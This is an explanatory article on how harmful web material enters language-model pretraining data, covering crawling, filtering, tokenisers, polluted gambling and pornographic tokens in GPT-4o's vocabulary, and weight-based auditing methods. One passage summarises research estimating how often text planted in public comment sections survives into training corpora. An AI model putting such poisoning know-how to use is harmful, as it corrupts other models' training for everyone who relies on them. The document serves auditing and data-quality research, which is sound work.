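# How harmful material enters AI pretraining data: deliberate, known, inadvertent and culturally disputed routes

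## How pretraining data is made and the four ways harmful material gets in

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a pretraining corpus, a body of text far too large for anyone to read. Most of that text comes from the public web, so it includes pornography, gambling spam, hate speech and dangerous instructions. Image models also learn from pictures on the web. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers have found illegal content in common pretraining datasets too.

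Outsiders can see traces of some of this material in a model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it uses to read and write text. The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o has more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a panel of experts labeled these tokens and marked 773 of them (46.6%) as pornography, gambling or other junk, including one that means "everyday lottery". It seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted lottery slogans in the vocabulary, but the tokens alone don't show whether somebody chose the underlying text, tolerated it, overlooked it or saw nothing wrong with it. To find out, one has to know how a corpus is made and who makes the decisions.

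### From the crawl to the trained model

Most developers begin with Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit that has copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models from 2019 to 2023 had used it. A program chooses the pages by scoring each web domain on how easily it can be reached through links from other sites, and it copies more pages from domains with higher scores. Staff intervene by hand only against spam, because a cluster of linked spam pages can trap the crawler. They deliberately leave hate speech in because people who study it need examples, and the director told Baack that classifying content is "up to the downstream user". Common Crawl also skips sites whose owners have put a file on their server to turn crawlers away.

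Estimates of how much pornography a web crawl contains depend on what counts as pornography. *What's in the Box?* (2021), an early audit, searched a sample of Common Crawl for terms from adult websites. At least one term appeared on 2.36% of the pages, and ten or more appeared on 0.73%.

The crawler stores mostly HTML code. The developer then runs a text extraction program, which pulls out the readable text and drops menus and similar page elements. The choice of program affects what else comes through. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated this step and found that 72% of reader comments survived it, while the main content of automatically placed advertisements never reached the text. Spam in the page itself can get through. Zhang and colleagues point to a Chinese news page in mC4, a public multilingual corpus,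 that has a mostly normal article in the middle and junk at the top and bottom. One gambling phrase appears 67 times on the page.

A small classifier then predicts the language of each document. Developers of English-only models keep documents that score above a threshold for English and discard the rest. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a corpus made from the discarded text, which is about 60% of all the text extracted from Common Crawl. The text in one language can have a far higher proportion of harmful material than the web as a whole. According to *Bailong* (2024), a report on a model for Traditional Chinese, the developers used a list of banned words to filter the Chinese part of OSCAR 23.01, another public web corpus, and removed about 90% of it for sexual content. Word lists also catch harmless pages, so the true share was probably lower, but still high.

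Developers next apply filters, the rules and classifiers that remove unwanted documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports the counts for an English-language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers started with 252.6 billion web documents. A blocklist of web addresses, meant for spam and adult sites, removed 0.9% of them. Rules on length removed 40% and rules on symbols another 22%. After a few more steps, including language identification, 38.7 billion documents remained. A developer can therefore truthfully report discarding 85% of the crawl, but an outsider can learn almost nothing about harmful text from that figure.

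The people who decide what a blocklist catches may have nothing to do with AI. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes a list with roughly 3.7 million adult entries. Fabrice Prigent updates it two or three times a week, and it is usually used to control internet access in schools. Developers make other filtering decisions themselves. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that its adult filter checks only the web address because word lists and classifiers that read the text also remove legal and medical pages and writing by minorities. For the corpus in *Dolma* (2024), the developers trained classifiers to flag hate and sexual content, compared two very different cut-offs, and planned stricter ones for later versions.

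Deduplication removes extra copies of documents. Ettinger and colleagues used it to reduce 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. Because it keeps one version of each document, it adds nothing new and removes only surplus copies of harmful material. It does change the proportions of the data. Spam on thousands of near-identical pages shrinks a great deal, but a few lines of spam on thousands of otherwise different pages shrink much less, because the search for repeated passages mainly catches stretches of 500 bytes or more.

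The developer then decides how much of each source to use. Ettinger and colleagues sorted their web pages into 24 topics, one of them "Adult Content", and 20 grades of quality. They trained many small models on different mixtures of topics and used the results to choose the proportions expected to score best on a set of test tasks. The best pages could be included up to seven times. This method did not take harm into account. The topic classifier also found only 57.5% of the adult pages in a test sample. It put the rest under other topics, where a well-written page might even be repeated.

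Mixing also brings in corpora that other people have cleaned, along with their decisions about what to keep. Baack found that most developers use a ready-made filtered version of Common Crawl. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes a Hindi corpus whose builders didn't apply their blocklist to ready-made datasets because these were "already pre-cleaned text". *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a Portuguese corpus whose builders processed only crawls newer than the datasets they borrowed, to avoid repeating work. Both teams still ran later filters over the borrowed text, and the Hindi team's included a toxicity score. Skipping the repeated work is sensible, but material that the first builder's address filter missed may never be checked by another address filter.

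Before training starts, the developer also needs a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary is usually built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Nobody picks the tokens individually, so a slogan that spammers paste often enough becomes a token.

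The sample used to build a tokeniser's vocabulary need not match the corpus that the model later learns from, and the vocabulary may come from another company. *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) records that Alibaba's Qwen team started from OpenAI's cl100k vocabulary and added Chinese and other words. *gpt oss*, the model card for OpenAI's open-weight models, describes a tokeniser that extends GPT-4o's and a filter for harmful content in the pretraining data, aimed especially at hazardous biosecurity knowledge. A model trained on filtered data can therefore still have lottery slogans in its vocabulary.

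Pretraining on the finished corpus produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. Some developers next train it on specially prepared data. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, much of it text written by other models, so harmful material can enter here too. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It changes what the model is likely to produce but does not remove anything from the corpus.

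### Miyashita's four routes

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) proposed four root causes, or routes, by which harmful material enters pretraining data, and attached a consequence to each. The proposal followed an analysis of model weights that found vocabulary unfit to print in Qwen2.5-1.5B, both before and after post-training.

| Route | Miyashita's term | What happened | Consequence |
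|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Deliberate inclusion | The developer chose the material or kept it on purpose | Legal liability |
| Known | Known omission | The developer knew of the material and did not give its removal priority | Accountability failure |
| Inadvertent | Inadvertent inclusion | The developer did not notice, because auditing or filtering fell short | Process failure, which better tools can address |
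| Disputed | Definitional divergence | Cultures, languages or legal systems differ on whether the material is harmful | Need for internationally harmonised standards |

Miyashita doesn't assign any case to a route, not even the Qwen vocabulary that prompted the scheme, and gives no test for telling the routes apart. Miyashita states the consequences in one sentence, without arguing for them. Whether deliberate inclusion brings legal liability, for instance, depends on the material and the country. Miyashita rightly presents the scheme as a starting point.

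### Where the scheme runs into trouble

The deliberate, known and inadvertent routes differ in the developer's state of mind, which outsiders rarely see. A pornographic page in a corpus looks the same whichever way it came in. Good documentation helps, but it doesn't settle what counts as knowing. Anyone who has used Common Crawl since 2021 could have read that a percent or two of its pages contain sexual terms. Almost nothing enters inadvertently any more if that sort of general knowledge is enough, but almost everything does if the developer must have known about the particular page, because nobody reads billions of pages. Miyashita does not choose between these readings. The most workable one is probably in between, and would require the developer to have known of a kind of material in a named source, such as gambling spam in the Chinese part of a certain corpus, because that is specific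 enough to act on.

The RefinedWeb filter is still an awkward case. It checks only web addresses, so the team must have expected some adult text from unlisted sites to get through. Under Miyashita's wording, that is the known route, which would make it an accountability failure. But the team published its choice and its reasons, which is roughly what an accountable developer should do.

The same material can count as deliberate, known or inadvertent depending on which organisation is being considered, since several usually handle the data before the model's developer does. For example, Common Crawl includes a racist forum post deliberately. The builder of a filtered corpus may know that it contains such posts but remove only the pornography. The model's developer may then trust the corpus without checking it, and so include the post inadvertently.

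A bigger gap is material that a third party plants. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text that an outsider tries to leave in public comments would end up in a training corpus. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages, then simulated the extraction and filtering instead of posting anything on live sites. The overall chance was 0.13% per page, about twice Wikipedia's share of documents in the Olmo 3 corpus. In Miyashita's scheme such material can only count as inadvertent, since the developer did not notice it, even though somebody intended it. Better tooling at the developer's end does not address that person or the website owner, who controls whether strangers can post at all. Ordinary gambling spam may well belong in this group, since the newsroom probably did not put those phrases on the news page in mC4.

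The route can also change over time while the data stays the same. Material that entered unnoticed is inadvertent until somebody reports it. If the developer reads the report and still trains the next model on that material, the next model has it by the known route. A finding about a route therefore needs a date and a model version.

Unlike the other three routes, the disputed route concerns whether material is harmful rather than how it gets in, so it can overlap with any of them. The expert panel helped write the definition used to count 773 tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary. It covers content that is "undesirable, uncommon, or useless" by the standards of mainstream Chinese linguistics, which includes phrases like "watch online". Counting only pornography and gambling gives 678. Some phrases have both an innocent and an obscene use. For example, one of the tokens translates as "green grass"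 and is also the name of well-known pornographic software. If a developer looked at that token and kept it as harmless, it would fall under both the deliberate and disputed routes.

### A decision procedure

Given these problems, asking four questions in order and recording each answer works better than looking for a single label. The gambling tokens in GPT-4o can serve as an example.

1. Is the item harmful, and by whose standard? The answer should name a law, a policy or a panel. Zhang and colleagues trace the gambling tokens to illegal Chinese-language websites. In a country with licensed online lotteries, some of the same phrases might be mere clutter. Where standards conflict, the item is disputed, and the remaining questions still apply.

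2. Who put it there? This means going back through the steps, from the author of the page to the crawler, the corpus builder and whoever built the tokeniser. In this case spammers presumably wrote the text, and a frequency count over OpenAI's sample turned it into tokens. Nothing suggests that anyone selected them.

3. Who knew, and when? Useful evidence has a date on it: an audit, a user's complaint, a release note. Zhang and colleagues offer no sign that OpenAI knew before it released GPT-4o. Afterwards, users raised the problem in OpenAI's own public code repository, and in August 2025 the vocabulary of GPT-5 was still the same.

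4. Would a reasonable check have found it? What is reasonable depends on the cost of looking. Miyashita passes on a practitioner's estimate that one person can read through a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens in half a day. The long Chinese tokens in GPT-4o's list are a small fraction of that, and a native speaker would have recognised many of them on sight.

Based on these answers, the tokens most likely entered GPT-4o inadvertently, because no one ran a quick check, and stayed in its successors by the known route. For a page deep inside the corpus, the answer to the last question would be different. No one can read 9.7 billion documents in half a day, so whether a reasonable check would have found the page depends on how well the available filters work.

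## What a model's vocabulary and weights reveal about its training data

Few developers publish the corpus behind a commercial model, so outsiders can't search it for harmful pages. But many developers release the vocabulary, because programmers need it to count tokens, and the developers of open-weight models also release the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training. Both hold clues to the text they were derived from, though a single model's vocabulary and weights may come from different text.

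### How a repeated phrase becomes a token

Byte-pair encoding repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens, so it favours repeated phrases. Suppose a ten-word sample contains "slot" five times, "hot" three times and "lot" twice. The program starts with the letters s, l, o, t and h as its tokens and can add three more.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | New token | "slot" is now |
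|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | o + t | 10 | ot | s, l, ot |
| 2 | l + ot | 7 | lot | s, lot |
| 3 | s + lot | 5 | slot | slot |

The vocabulary is now full. "Slot" has its own token, but the program still has to split "hot" into "h" and "ot". "Hot" is more common in everyday English, but "slot" got a token because this sample came from a source that mentions slot machines often.

The intermediate tokens "ot" and "lot" stay in the vocabulary after longer tokens have been built from them. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, a study of tokens that models barely encounter in training, Land and Bartolo (2024) found " TheNitrome" in the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It is a piece of the username TheNitromeFan. Tokens are numbered in the order they were merged, so a low number generally means a common string.

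Most tokenisers split text at spaces before merging, which limits English tokens to about a word. Chinese has no spaces between words, so merging can turn a whole slogan into a single token. GPT-4o's token for "everyday lottery" is five characters long. Ordinary Chinese sentences vary too much for many strings of that length to recur often, but spammers paste the same string thousands of times.

### Polluted tokens in GPT-4o and other models

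Soon after GPT-4o came out, several researchers looked through its longest Chinese tokens. More than 90 of the top 100 came from spam websites, according to a journalist's account quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem*. Zhang and colleagues report a share of 46.6% for all Chinese tokens with three or more characters. In a larger set of 3,920 Chinese tokens, most of them shorter, the share was 23%. These figures are compatible because longer tokens are more likely to be spam, so a percentage means little without the length cut-off.

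Six experts with doctorates and six undergraduates, all native speakers, labeled the phrases. When they weren't sure about a phrase, they searched Google for it in a private window and labeled it as pornography or gambling if at least three of the first five results fell into that category. A label therefore reflects where a phrase appeared on the web in 2025, which isn't quite the same as what it means.

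Zhang and colleagues used these labels to train a detector to use on other companies' models. The detector is a language model that reads each token together with ten search results.

| Vocabulary | Pornography | Gambling | Other junk | Total | Share of long Chinese tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 219 | 459 | 95 | 773 | 46.6% |
| BLOOM | 8 | 0 | 110 | 118 | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 | 1 | 13 | 34 | 48 | 1.0% |
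| GLM-4 | 4 | 2 | 13 | 19 | 0.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 17 | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The gap between GPT-4o and the others may be even wider, because the detector flags harmless tokens. Its games category should cover only unauthorised services, but the 26 game tokens it found in Qwen include "Honor of Kings", a mainstream mobile game, and the phrase "play game". One of the six DeepSeek tokens it labels pornographic means "sexual disease". Zhang and colleagues give no error rate for the detector.

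The table does not reliably rank the models' training data. Qwen's vocabulary is an older OpenAI vocabulary with common Chinese words added, so it would look clean even if the corpus were full of casino advertisements. GPT-4's zero is also weak evidence, because its vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens and a phrase had to be extremely common to be among them. Meta's Llama 3 vocabulary combines the 100,000 tokens of OpenAI's older tokeniser, which GPT-4 uses, with 28,000 more, and even this larger set has only about 100 long Chinese tokens.

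The polluted tokens also cause errors when they appear in prompts. Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to explain tokens and to repeat them exactly. DeepSeek-V3, another company's model, graded the explanations. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but only 43.7% of polluted ones, and it repeated 96.0% of the normal tokens but only 54.2% of the polluted ones. The newer GPT-4.1 did about as badly.

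GPT-4-turbo is a useful control because its vocabulary has no polluted tokens. It splits the same phrases into smaller, ordinary tokens. It repeated all the phrases correctly and explained 72.2% of them, compared with 86.1% of normal tokens, so the phrases are somewhat harder to explain regardless of vocabulary. But that gap is only about 14 points, while GPT-4o's score dropped by 44. Most of GPT-4o's loss seems to come from encoding each phrase as a single token that the model has barely learned.

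### From a token's rank to a share of the corpus

Since common strings get low numbers, a token's number gives a rough idea of how often the string occurred. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a formula. They built tokenisers from open corpora, where they could count every token, and plotted the counts against the token numbers on logarithmic scales. The points form a band with fairly straight edges. A line through the middle of it gives

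$$F(t_i) = e^{a} \cdot i^{\,b}$$

where $F(t_i)$ is the estimated frequency of token number $i$, and $a$ and $b$ come from the fit. The exponent $b$ is negative. If it were exactly −1, a token with twice the number would be half as common, which is roughly what Zipf's law describes for words in ordinary text. Two more lines mark the top and bottom of the band. Simple logic limits the frequencies as well: every "slot" contains a "lot", so "slot" can't be the commoner of the two.

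The method estimates how much of a corpus's Chinese text is polluted. It multiplies each polluted token's frequency by its length in bytes, adds up the results, and divides the total by the same sum for all Chinese tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested this method on mC4, the public corpus with the gambling-ridden news page. They built a tokeniser from a random part of mC4, used the detector to identify the polluted tokens, and applied a formula fitted to four other corpora. They estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted. Checking the tokens in mC4 itself gave the true figure, 2.14%. The estimate was too high by nearly half, but it was still good enough to distinguish a corpus with a few percent of spam from one with almost none. The breakdown by category, such as pornography or gambling, was less reliable.

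The researchers also tested whether a formula fitted to one corpus works on another. For three of the four corpora, at least 96% of the polluted tokens fell between the predicted limits. For Dolma, an open corpus mostly in English, only 60% to 69% fell within limits predicted from another corpus. Even the good results are weaker than they look, because the limits are wide enough to hold nearly all the points in the corpus they came from, and the researchers had mixed the same specially collected Chinese pages into all four corpora. A company's secret corpus might resemble Dolma more than the other three, and nobody outside the company could tell.

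The best-known result concerns a Japanese pornographic actress whose name, written in Chinese characters, is a single token in GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues estimated that pages about this performer make up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data. They got there in four steps:

1. The token's number is 185,946. By the formula, the name itself makes up 0.000085% of the Chinese text.
2. They collected pages from Common Crawl that contain the name and measured what share of the text on those pages it takes up. Their result implies about 0.017%, or one part in 6,000.
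3. Dividing 0.000085% by 0.017% gives 0.5%, the share of Chinese text that such pages would have to make up.
4. As a check, they mixed pages of this kind into the Pile, an open corpus, at 0.5% and built a new tokeniser. The name came out as token 181,497, close to its number in GPT-4o, and so did three fragments of it. Other proportions gave clearly different numbers.

Zhang and colleagues rightly call this speculation, because the calculation assumes that OpenAI's pages mention the name as sparsely as the ones they collected. If spam pages in OpenAI's sample repeated it ten times as densely, the estimate would fall to 0.05%. The check in step 4 has a different problem. The Pile is overwhelmingly English, and 0.5% of that mixture is a share of all its text, whereas the estimate in step 3 is a share of the Chinese text alone. Half a percent of the Chinese text would be a much smaller share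 of a whole multilingual corpus.

Zhang and colleagues' related claim that the name appears about 2.6 times as often as a common Chinese greeting (token 188,633) is misleading. The two token numbers are so close that the formula should give almost equal frequencies, perhaps a few percent apart. The 2.6 comes almost entirely from weighting by length, because the five-character name fills more bytes each time it appears than the two-character greeting.

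A bigger doubt about the calculation is that token numbers depend on the text OpenAI used to build the tokeniser, so the 0.5% can only be a share of that text. Only the model's weights can help show whether it later learned from the same pages.

### Decomposing the output matrix

Miyashita, whose four routes this reference uses, looked for harmful vocabulary in the weights. At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. It then multiplies this list by the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. In GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the matrix has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns.

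Singular value decomposition is a standard way to break such a matrix into simpler parts:

$$W = U S V^{\top}$$

Here $W$ is the output matrix. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in which the hidden state can point. $S$ holds a singular value for each direction, which measures how strongly that direction affects the scores. $U$ has a column for each direction, with an entry for every token. If the hidden state points along direction $i$, the score of token $v$ is $S_i \times U_{v,i}$, so this direction gives the highest scores to the tokens with the highest entries in column $i$ of $U$.

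This takes five lines of code. The first two run the decomposition, and a three-line loop picks the tokens with the highest entries in each column and turns them back into text. It doesn't require running the model or writing a prompt. Miyashita looked at the top 20 tokens for each of the 30 strongest directions.

Two scores go with the lists. The Vocabulary Cluster Score measures how alike the top tokens are as far as the matrix is concerned. It is the average cosine similarity between their rows:

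$$C_i = \binom{k}{2}^{-1} \sum_{a<b} \cos\theta_{ab}$$

where $k$ is the number of tokens and $\theta_{ab}$ is the angle between the rows for tokens $a$ and $b$. Rows that all point the same way would score 1, and unrelated rows score about 0. The Weighted Projection Score is for finding tokens that the model hardly uses:

$$\mathrm{WPS}(v) = \sum_{k} S_k\,|U_{v,k}|$$

A token's score adds up the sizes of its row's coordinates, because $S_k U_{v,k}$ is the row's coordinate along direction $k$. A low score therefore mostly means that the row is short, although Miyashita explains it as a sign that the row points in unimportant directions. A token counts as suspicious if its score is more than two standard deviations below the average.

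The lists differed greatly across the three models Miyashita compared. In GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest direction is associated with punctuation and words such as "the" and "and", and others with programming terms, Chinese characters or plural nouns. Google's Gemma-2-2B has several directions full of words spelled as they appear in old printed books, where a long "s" looks like an "f", as in "houfe". In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, the tightest clusters consist of Korean characters, and several looser ones contain vocabulary that Miyashita considered unfit to print.

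Miyashita also compared the base versions of Gemma and Qwen with their post-trained versions. Gemma's lists hardly changed, and the cluster scores in its two versions were within 0.003 of each other. In Qwen, post-training replaced some clusters of brackets and punctuation with Turkish, Korean and English words. The unprintable clusters appeared both before and after post-training, with similar scores. This is evidence that they date from pretraining, as Miyashita concludes, but it doesn't show how often the tuned model would write such words.

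### What the decomposition misses

The method takes little compute, and anyone with the weights can try it, but it can miss a lot as a safety check. Thirty lists of 20 tokens contain at most 600 different tokens, or 0.3% of GPT-OSS's vocabulary, and the harmful tokens may not be among them.

It also looks at only one end of each column. The signs in a singular value decomposition are arbitrary, because flipping all the signs in column $i$ of $U$ and in the matching direction of $V$ leaves the product unchanged. The software therefore determines whether a given group of tokens gets the highest entries or the lowest. The tokens at the low end are the ones the model makes more likely when the hidden state points the opposite way, so they matter just as much. A cluster of gambling slogans there would never appear in Miyashita's lists. Printing both ends would fix this with about one more line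 of code.

The Qwen finding is hard to assess because Miyashita offers the list of tokens only to researchers who ask. The weights are public, so anybody can rerun the code, but a reader still can't tell which words Miyashita objected to, how many there were, or whether other people would agree. Zhang and colleagues' detector found only 14 pornographic or gambling tokens in the same vocabulary. It covered only Chinese tokens of three or more characters, so Miyashita may have seen shorter ones or tokens in other languages, but the two results can't be compared without the list.

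The published numbers also contain small inconsistencies. The strongest direction in GPT-OSS has a cluster score of 0.30 in the main text and 0.41 in the appendix. For Qwen, the maximum in the table is 0.64, but clusters at 0.66 appear in the text. These differences don't change the argument, but they are a reason to rerun the code before relying on a particular score.

A more serious problem is that Miyashita assumes a cluster in a strong direction comes from text that was plentiful in the corpus, and so infers that old books have a dominant influence on Gemma. Land and Bartolo's work suggests that such a cluster could instead come from tokens the model rarely saw. Training lowers the model's score for every token that isn't the right answer. A token that is never the right answer is adjusted in the same way again and again, so the rows of rarely seen tokens end up pointing in much the same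 direction. "Houfe", "Jefus" and "Monfieur" have little in common except their spelling, yet their cluster scores are close to 0.9, as one would expect if Gemma had barely seen them. Land and Bartolo tested 5,117 suspicious tokens in an earlier Gemma model with a vocabulary of the same size and found that it could hardly produce 3,161 of them. Old books may well have been plentiful in the tokeniser's sample but had little influence on the model.

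The method fails most clearly on GPT-OSS. Miyashita reports that GPT-OSS has no clusters like the unprintable ones in Qwen. But it uses GPT-4o's vocabulary with some additions, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It therefore has all 773 polluted tokens, and its vocabulary is by far the most polluted of the three models. A clean result from this method is not reassuring unless someone has also read the vocabulary.

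### Gambling tokens that look barely trained

The gambling tokens do appear elsewhere in Miyashita's results, near the bottom of the Weighted Projection Scores for GPT-OSS. The average score is 9.95. The lowest scores, at about 0.63, belong to reserved tokens that OpenAI set aside and never used. Just above them, at about 0.87, is a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases. Judging by the output matrix, the model learned almost as little about these phrases as about the unused tokens.

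This is odd if a phrase had to be common to get into the vocabulary. The most likely explanation is that the tokeniser and the model were trained on different text. Developers often use the same corpus for both, as Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, but they don't have to.

Land and Bartolo measured what happens when a tokeniser and its model are trained on different data. They took the 2% of each vocabulary that looked least trained, leaving out tokens they couldn't test, and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. GPT-NeoX-20B, whose tokeniser and model were both trained on the Pile, had 10 confirmed tokens out of 993. GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokeniser, had 200 out of 999. OLMo 1.7, an older relative of Olmo 3, used GPT-NeoX's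 tokeniser with different training data and had 178 out of 993.

OLMo's training data is public, so Land and Bartolo could also test the method properly. They counted how often each token occurred in the first pass through the data, and the traces in the weights tracked those counts closely, from the rarest tokens to the most common. When they ran the repetition test on nearly the whole vocabulary, 191 tokens failed, and 175 of them were in the suspicious 2%. Nobody has tested Miyashita's score in this way, but it measures something similar.

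The results for GPT-4o are consistent with this. A model should easily copy a token that appeared many times in its training data, but GPT-4o failed to copy nearly half of the polluted tokens.

Zhang and colleagues instead suggest that the failures occur because the spam was common in pretraining but absent from post-training, so the model learned to associate the phrases with one another but not to use them in conversation. As evidence, they note that GPT-4o tends to answer one polluted token with others, and that such phrases appear side by side on the news page in mC4. But that page shows how spam looks in a public corpus, not what OpenAI trained on. GPT-4o might also confuse polluted tokens with one another if their rows are nearly identical because it barely saw them. It is also hard to see how phrases common throughout pretraining could have scores close to those of unused tokens.

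Some evidence suggests that the model was trained on part of the spam. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the input matrix of GPT-OSS, which converts each token into a row of numbers. During training, a row changes only when its token occurs in the text, apart from a routine shrinking that many developers apply to all weights. Rows for unused tokens should therefore become very short. About 936 rows were very short, nearly all of them for reserved tokens and stray bytes. The rows for the gambling and pornography tokens were among the longest of any non-English tokens.

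A reader of the post objected that many things affect the length of a row, and that the argument would fail if GPT-OSS used a single matrix for input and output. OpenAI's parameter counts show that the matrices are separate. It lists 1.16 billion parameters for the two together, which is what two matrices of 201,088 by 2,880 would need. The first objection still holds, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company shrinks its weights, and a few appearances in training might be enough to make a token's row long.

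Finke also asked GPT-5 and GPT-OSS models, four times each, to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name the language. All the models recognised a phrase that means roughly "watch explicit videos for free". A model has no direct access to the characters inside a token, so it must have learned the meaning from text that contained the token. The models gave wrong answers for many of the other tokens every time. Claude 4, from another company, answered correctly throughout, so the phrases are not too obscure to translate.

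The tokens that the models recognised tended to have more search hits on GitHub, a website where programmers share code (the rank correlation was 0.448). Some of those hits are spam, but others are lists of phrases that programmers use to block spam, so a model could have learned the name of a pornographic website from one of these lists. Finke cautions that the correlation doesn't prove that GitHub was the source, because phrases with many hits there may be more common everywhere.

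The model's training data probably contained a little of the spam, but much less than the tokeniser's did. A filter could have caused the difference if OpenAI built the tokeniser from raw text and cleaned only the text for the model. But the filter OpenAI reports was aimed especially at biosecurity, and the model card doesn't mention gambling. Deduplication could have had a similar effect by removing thousands of copies of the same advertisement. So could the choice of sources, since the card describes a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. The weights can't show which of these happened. GPT-4o may also have had different training data from GPT-OSS, although its trouble with copying suggests that its data didn't contain much of the spam either.

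If the name had appeared on that many pages of the model's training data, the model should have learned it. The estimate of 0.5%, if it is right at all, therefore most likely describes the text used to train the tokeniser.

### What a polluted token proves

The best evidence that polluted tokens come from web text is an experiment on Korean. *KORMo* (2025) describes a Korean and English model from KAIST, a South Korean university. Its developers built several tokenisers from 20 gigabytes of text each, two of them with text that was 15% Korean. One of these two used only synthetic text, written by other language models. The other used some English web text and took just under a third of its Korean from FineWeb2, the filtered web corpus. The developers then searched the vocabularies for harmful tokens.

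The tokeniser built with web text had more than 80 harmful tokens, nearly all of them from advertisements for escorts and online casinos, while the one built from synthetic text had four. The difference came from less than a gigabyte of Korean web pages, which somebody else had already filtered. Some of the labels are doubtful, since the list of harmful tokens includes a piece of the word "Ethiopia" and the ordinary word for a business trip, which escort services use in their advertising. Removing a handful of mislabelled tokens would still leave a very large gap between the two tokenisers.

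In the same comparison, HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, had dozens of tokens from escort and gambling advertisements. Llama had only four harmful Korean tokens, but Korean makes up 1.8% of its vocabulary, so there was little room for more.

A polluted token is good evidence that a phrase was common in the text used to build the tokeniser. The phrase may still have come from only a few pages, since one page can repeat a phrase dozens of times, as the news page in mC4 does. The model's developer may not have collected those pages, because many developers reuse another company's vocabulary.

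A clean vocabulary proves even less about the training data. KORMo's developers chose a tokeniser trained without web text, partly to avoid harmful tokens. They then trained the model on about 42 billion tokens of Korean web text, filtered from more than a trillion. If some escort advertisements survived that filtering, the vocabulary would not show it.

Someone who finds a suspicious token can narrow down its origin in an afternoon. A web search for the exact phrase shows what kind of page it comes from. Asking the model to copy and translate the token gives a first indication of whether the model has learned it. If the weights are public, comparing the token's row with the rows of reserved tokens gives further evidence. If the model can't copy or translate the token and its row resembles those of reserved tokens, the token probably appeared only in the text used to build the tokeniser.

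The remaining question for OpenAI is whether it filtered the tokeniser's training text in the same way as the model's, because the answer affects which route the spam took. If OpenAI removed gambling pages from the corpus but had already built the vocabulary from unfiltered text, its staff knew about this kind of spam and kept most of it out of the corpus. They would have overlooked the copy in the vocabulary, which would make that copy inadvertent. If OpenAI applied no such filter, the route would still depend on whether anyone there knew what the Chinese text contained.

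A model's vocabulary can reveal only material that is repeated word for word. Spam is repeated this way because advertisers want the same phrase on as many pages as possible. Instructions for making a weapon and much hate speech consist mostly of ordinary words, which byte-pair encoding splits into the same tokens as those in a recipe or a news report. Finding this material requires examining the documents themselves.

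## What text filters miss, and how to measure it

Developers rely almost entirely on filters to check the documents in a corpus. How much a good filter would have caught partly determines whether a harmful page that got through counts as inadvertent in Miyashita's sense.

Precision and recall describe a filter's accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that the filter flags. Neither number means much without the other, because a filter can get perfect recall by flagging everything, or perfect precision by flagging only one obviously harmful page.

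### Word lists and blocked addresses

The simplest filter removes any text that contains a word from a list. It is fast, and anyone can inspect the list, but many of the words have innocent uses. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran two well-known lists over English pages from Common Crawl. The most frequent matches for the Shutterstock list of sexual terms included "dick", which is also a man's first name. The most frequent matches for the other list, of slurs from the Hatebase database, included "married to".

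These false matches add up in a large corpus. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) indexed 8.6 trillion tokens of training data for Apertus, an open Swiss model. It found a term from the sexual list in 661.6 million English documents, even though the data had already been filtered. "Sex", "sexual" and "sexually" alone had 251.9 million hits. The French version of the list matched 202.5 million documents, and nearly all the hits were for "con", "péter" and "bitte". "Con" also means "with" in Spanish and Italian, and "bitte" is German for "please", so if the search covered pages in other languages, most of the French hits are probably harmless.

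A list also misses every term that isn't on it. This one has 403 English entries but only 14 Filipino ones, so the low Filipino count (0.6 million documents) is weak evidence that Filipino pages contain little abuse.

Lists go out of date too. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese part of Common Crawl in February of each year from 2021 to 2026. About 15% of the gambling tokens found in either of two consecutive years appeared in both, compared with 48% for ordinary vocabulary. A list of gambling brands compiled in one year would miss most of the next year's.

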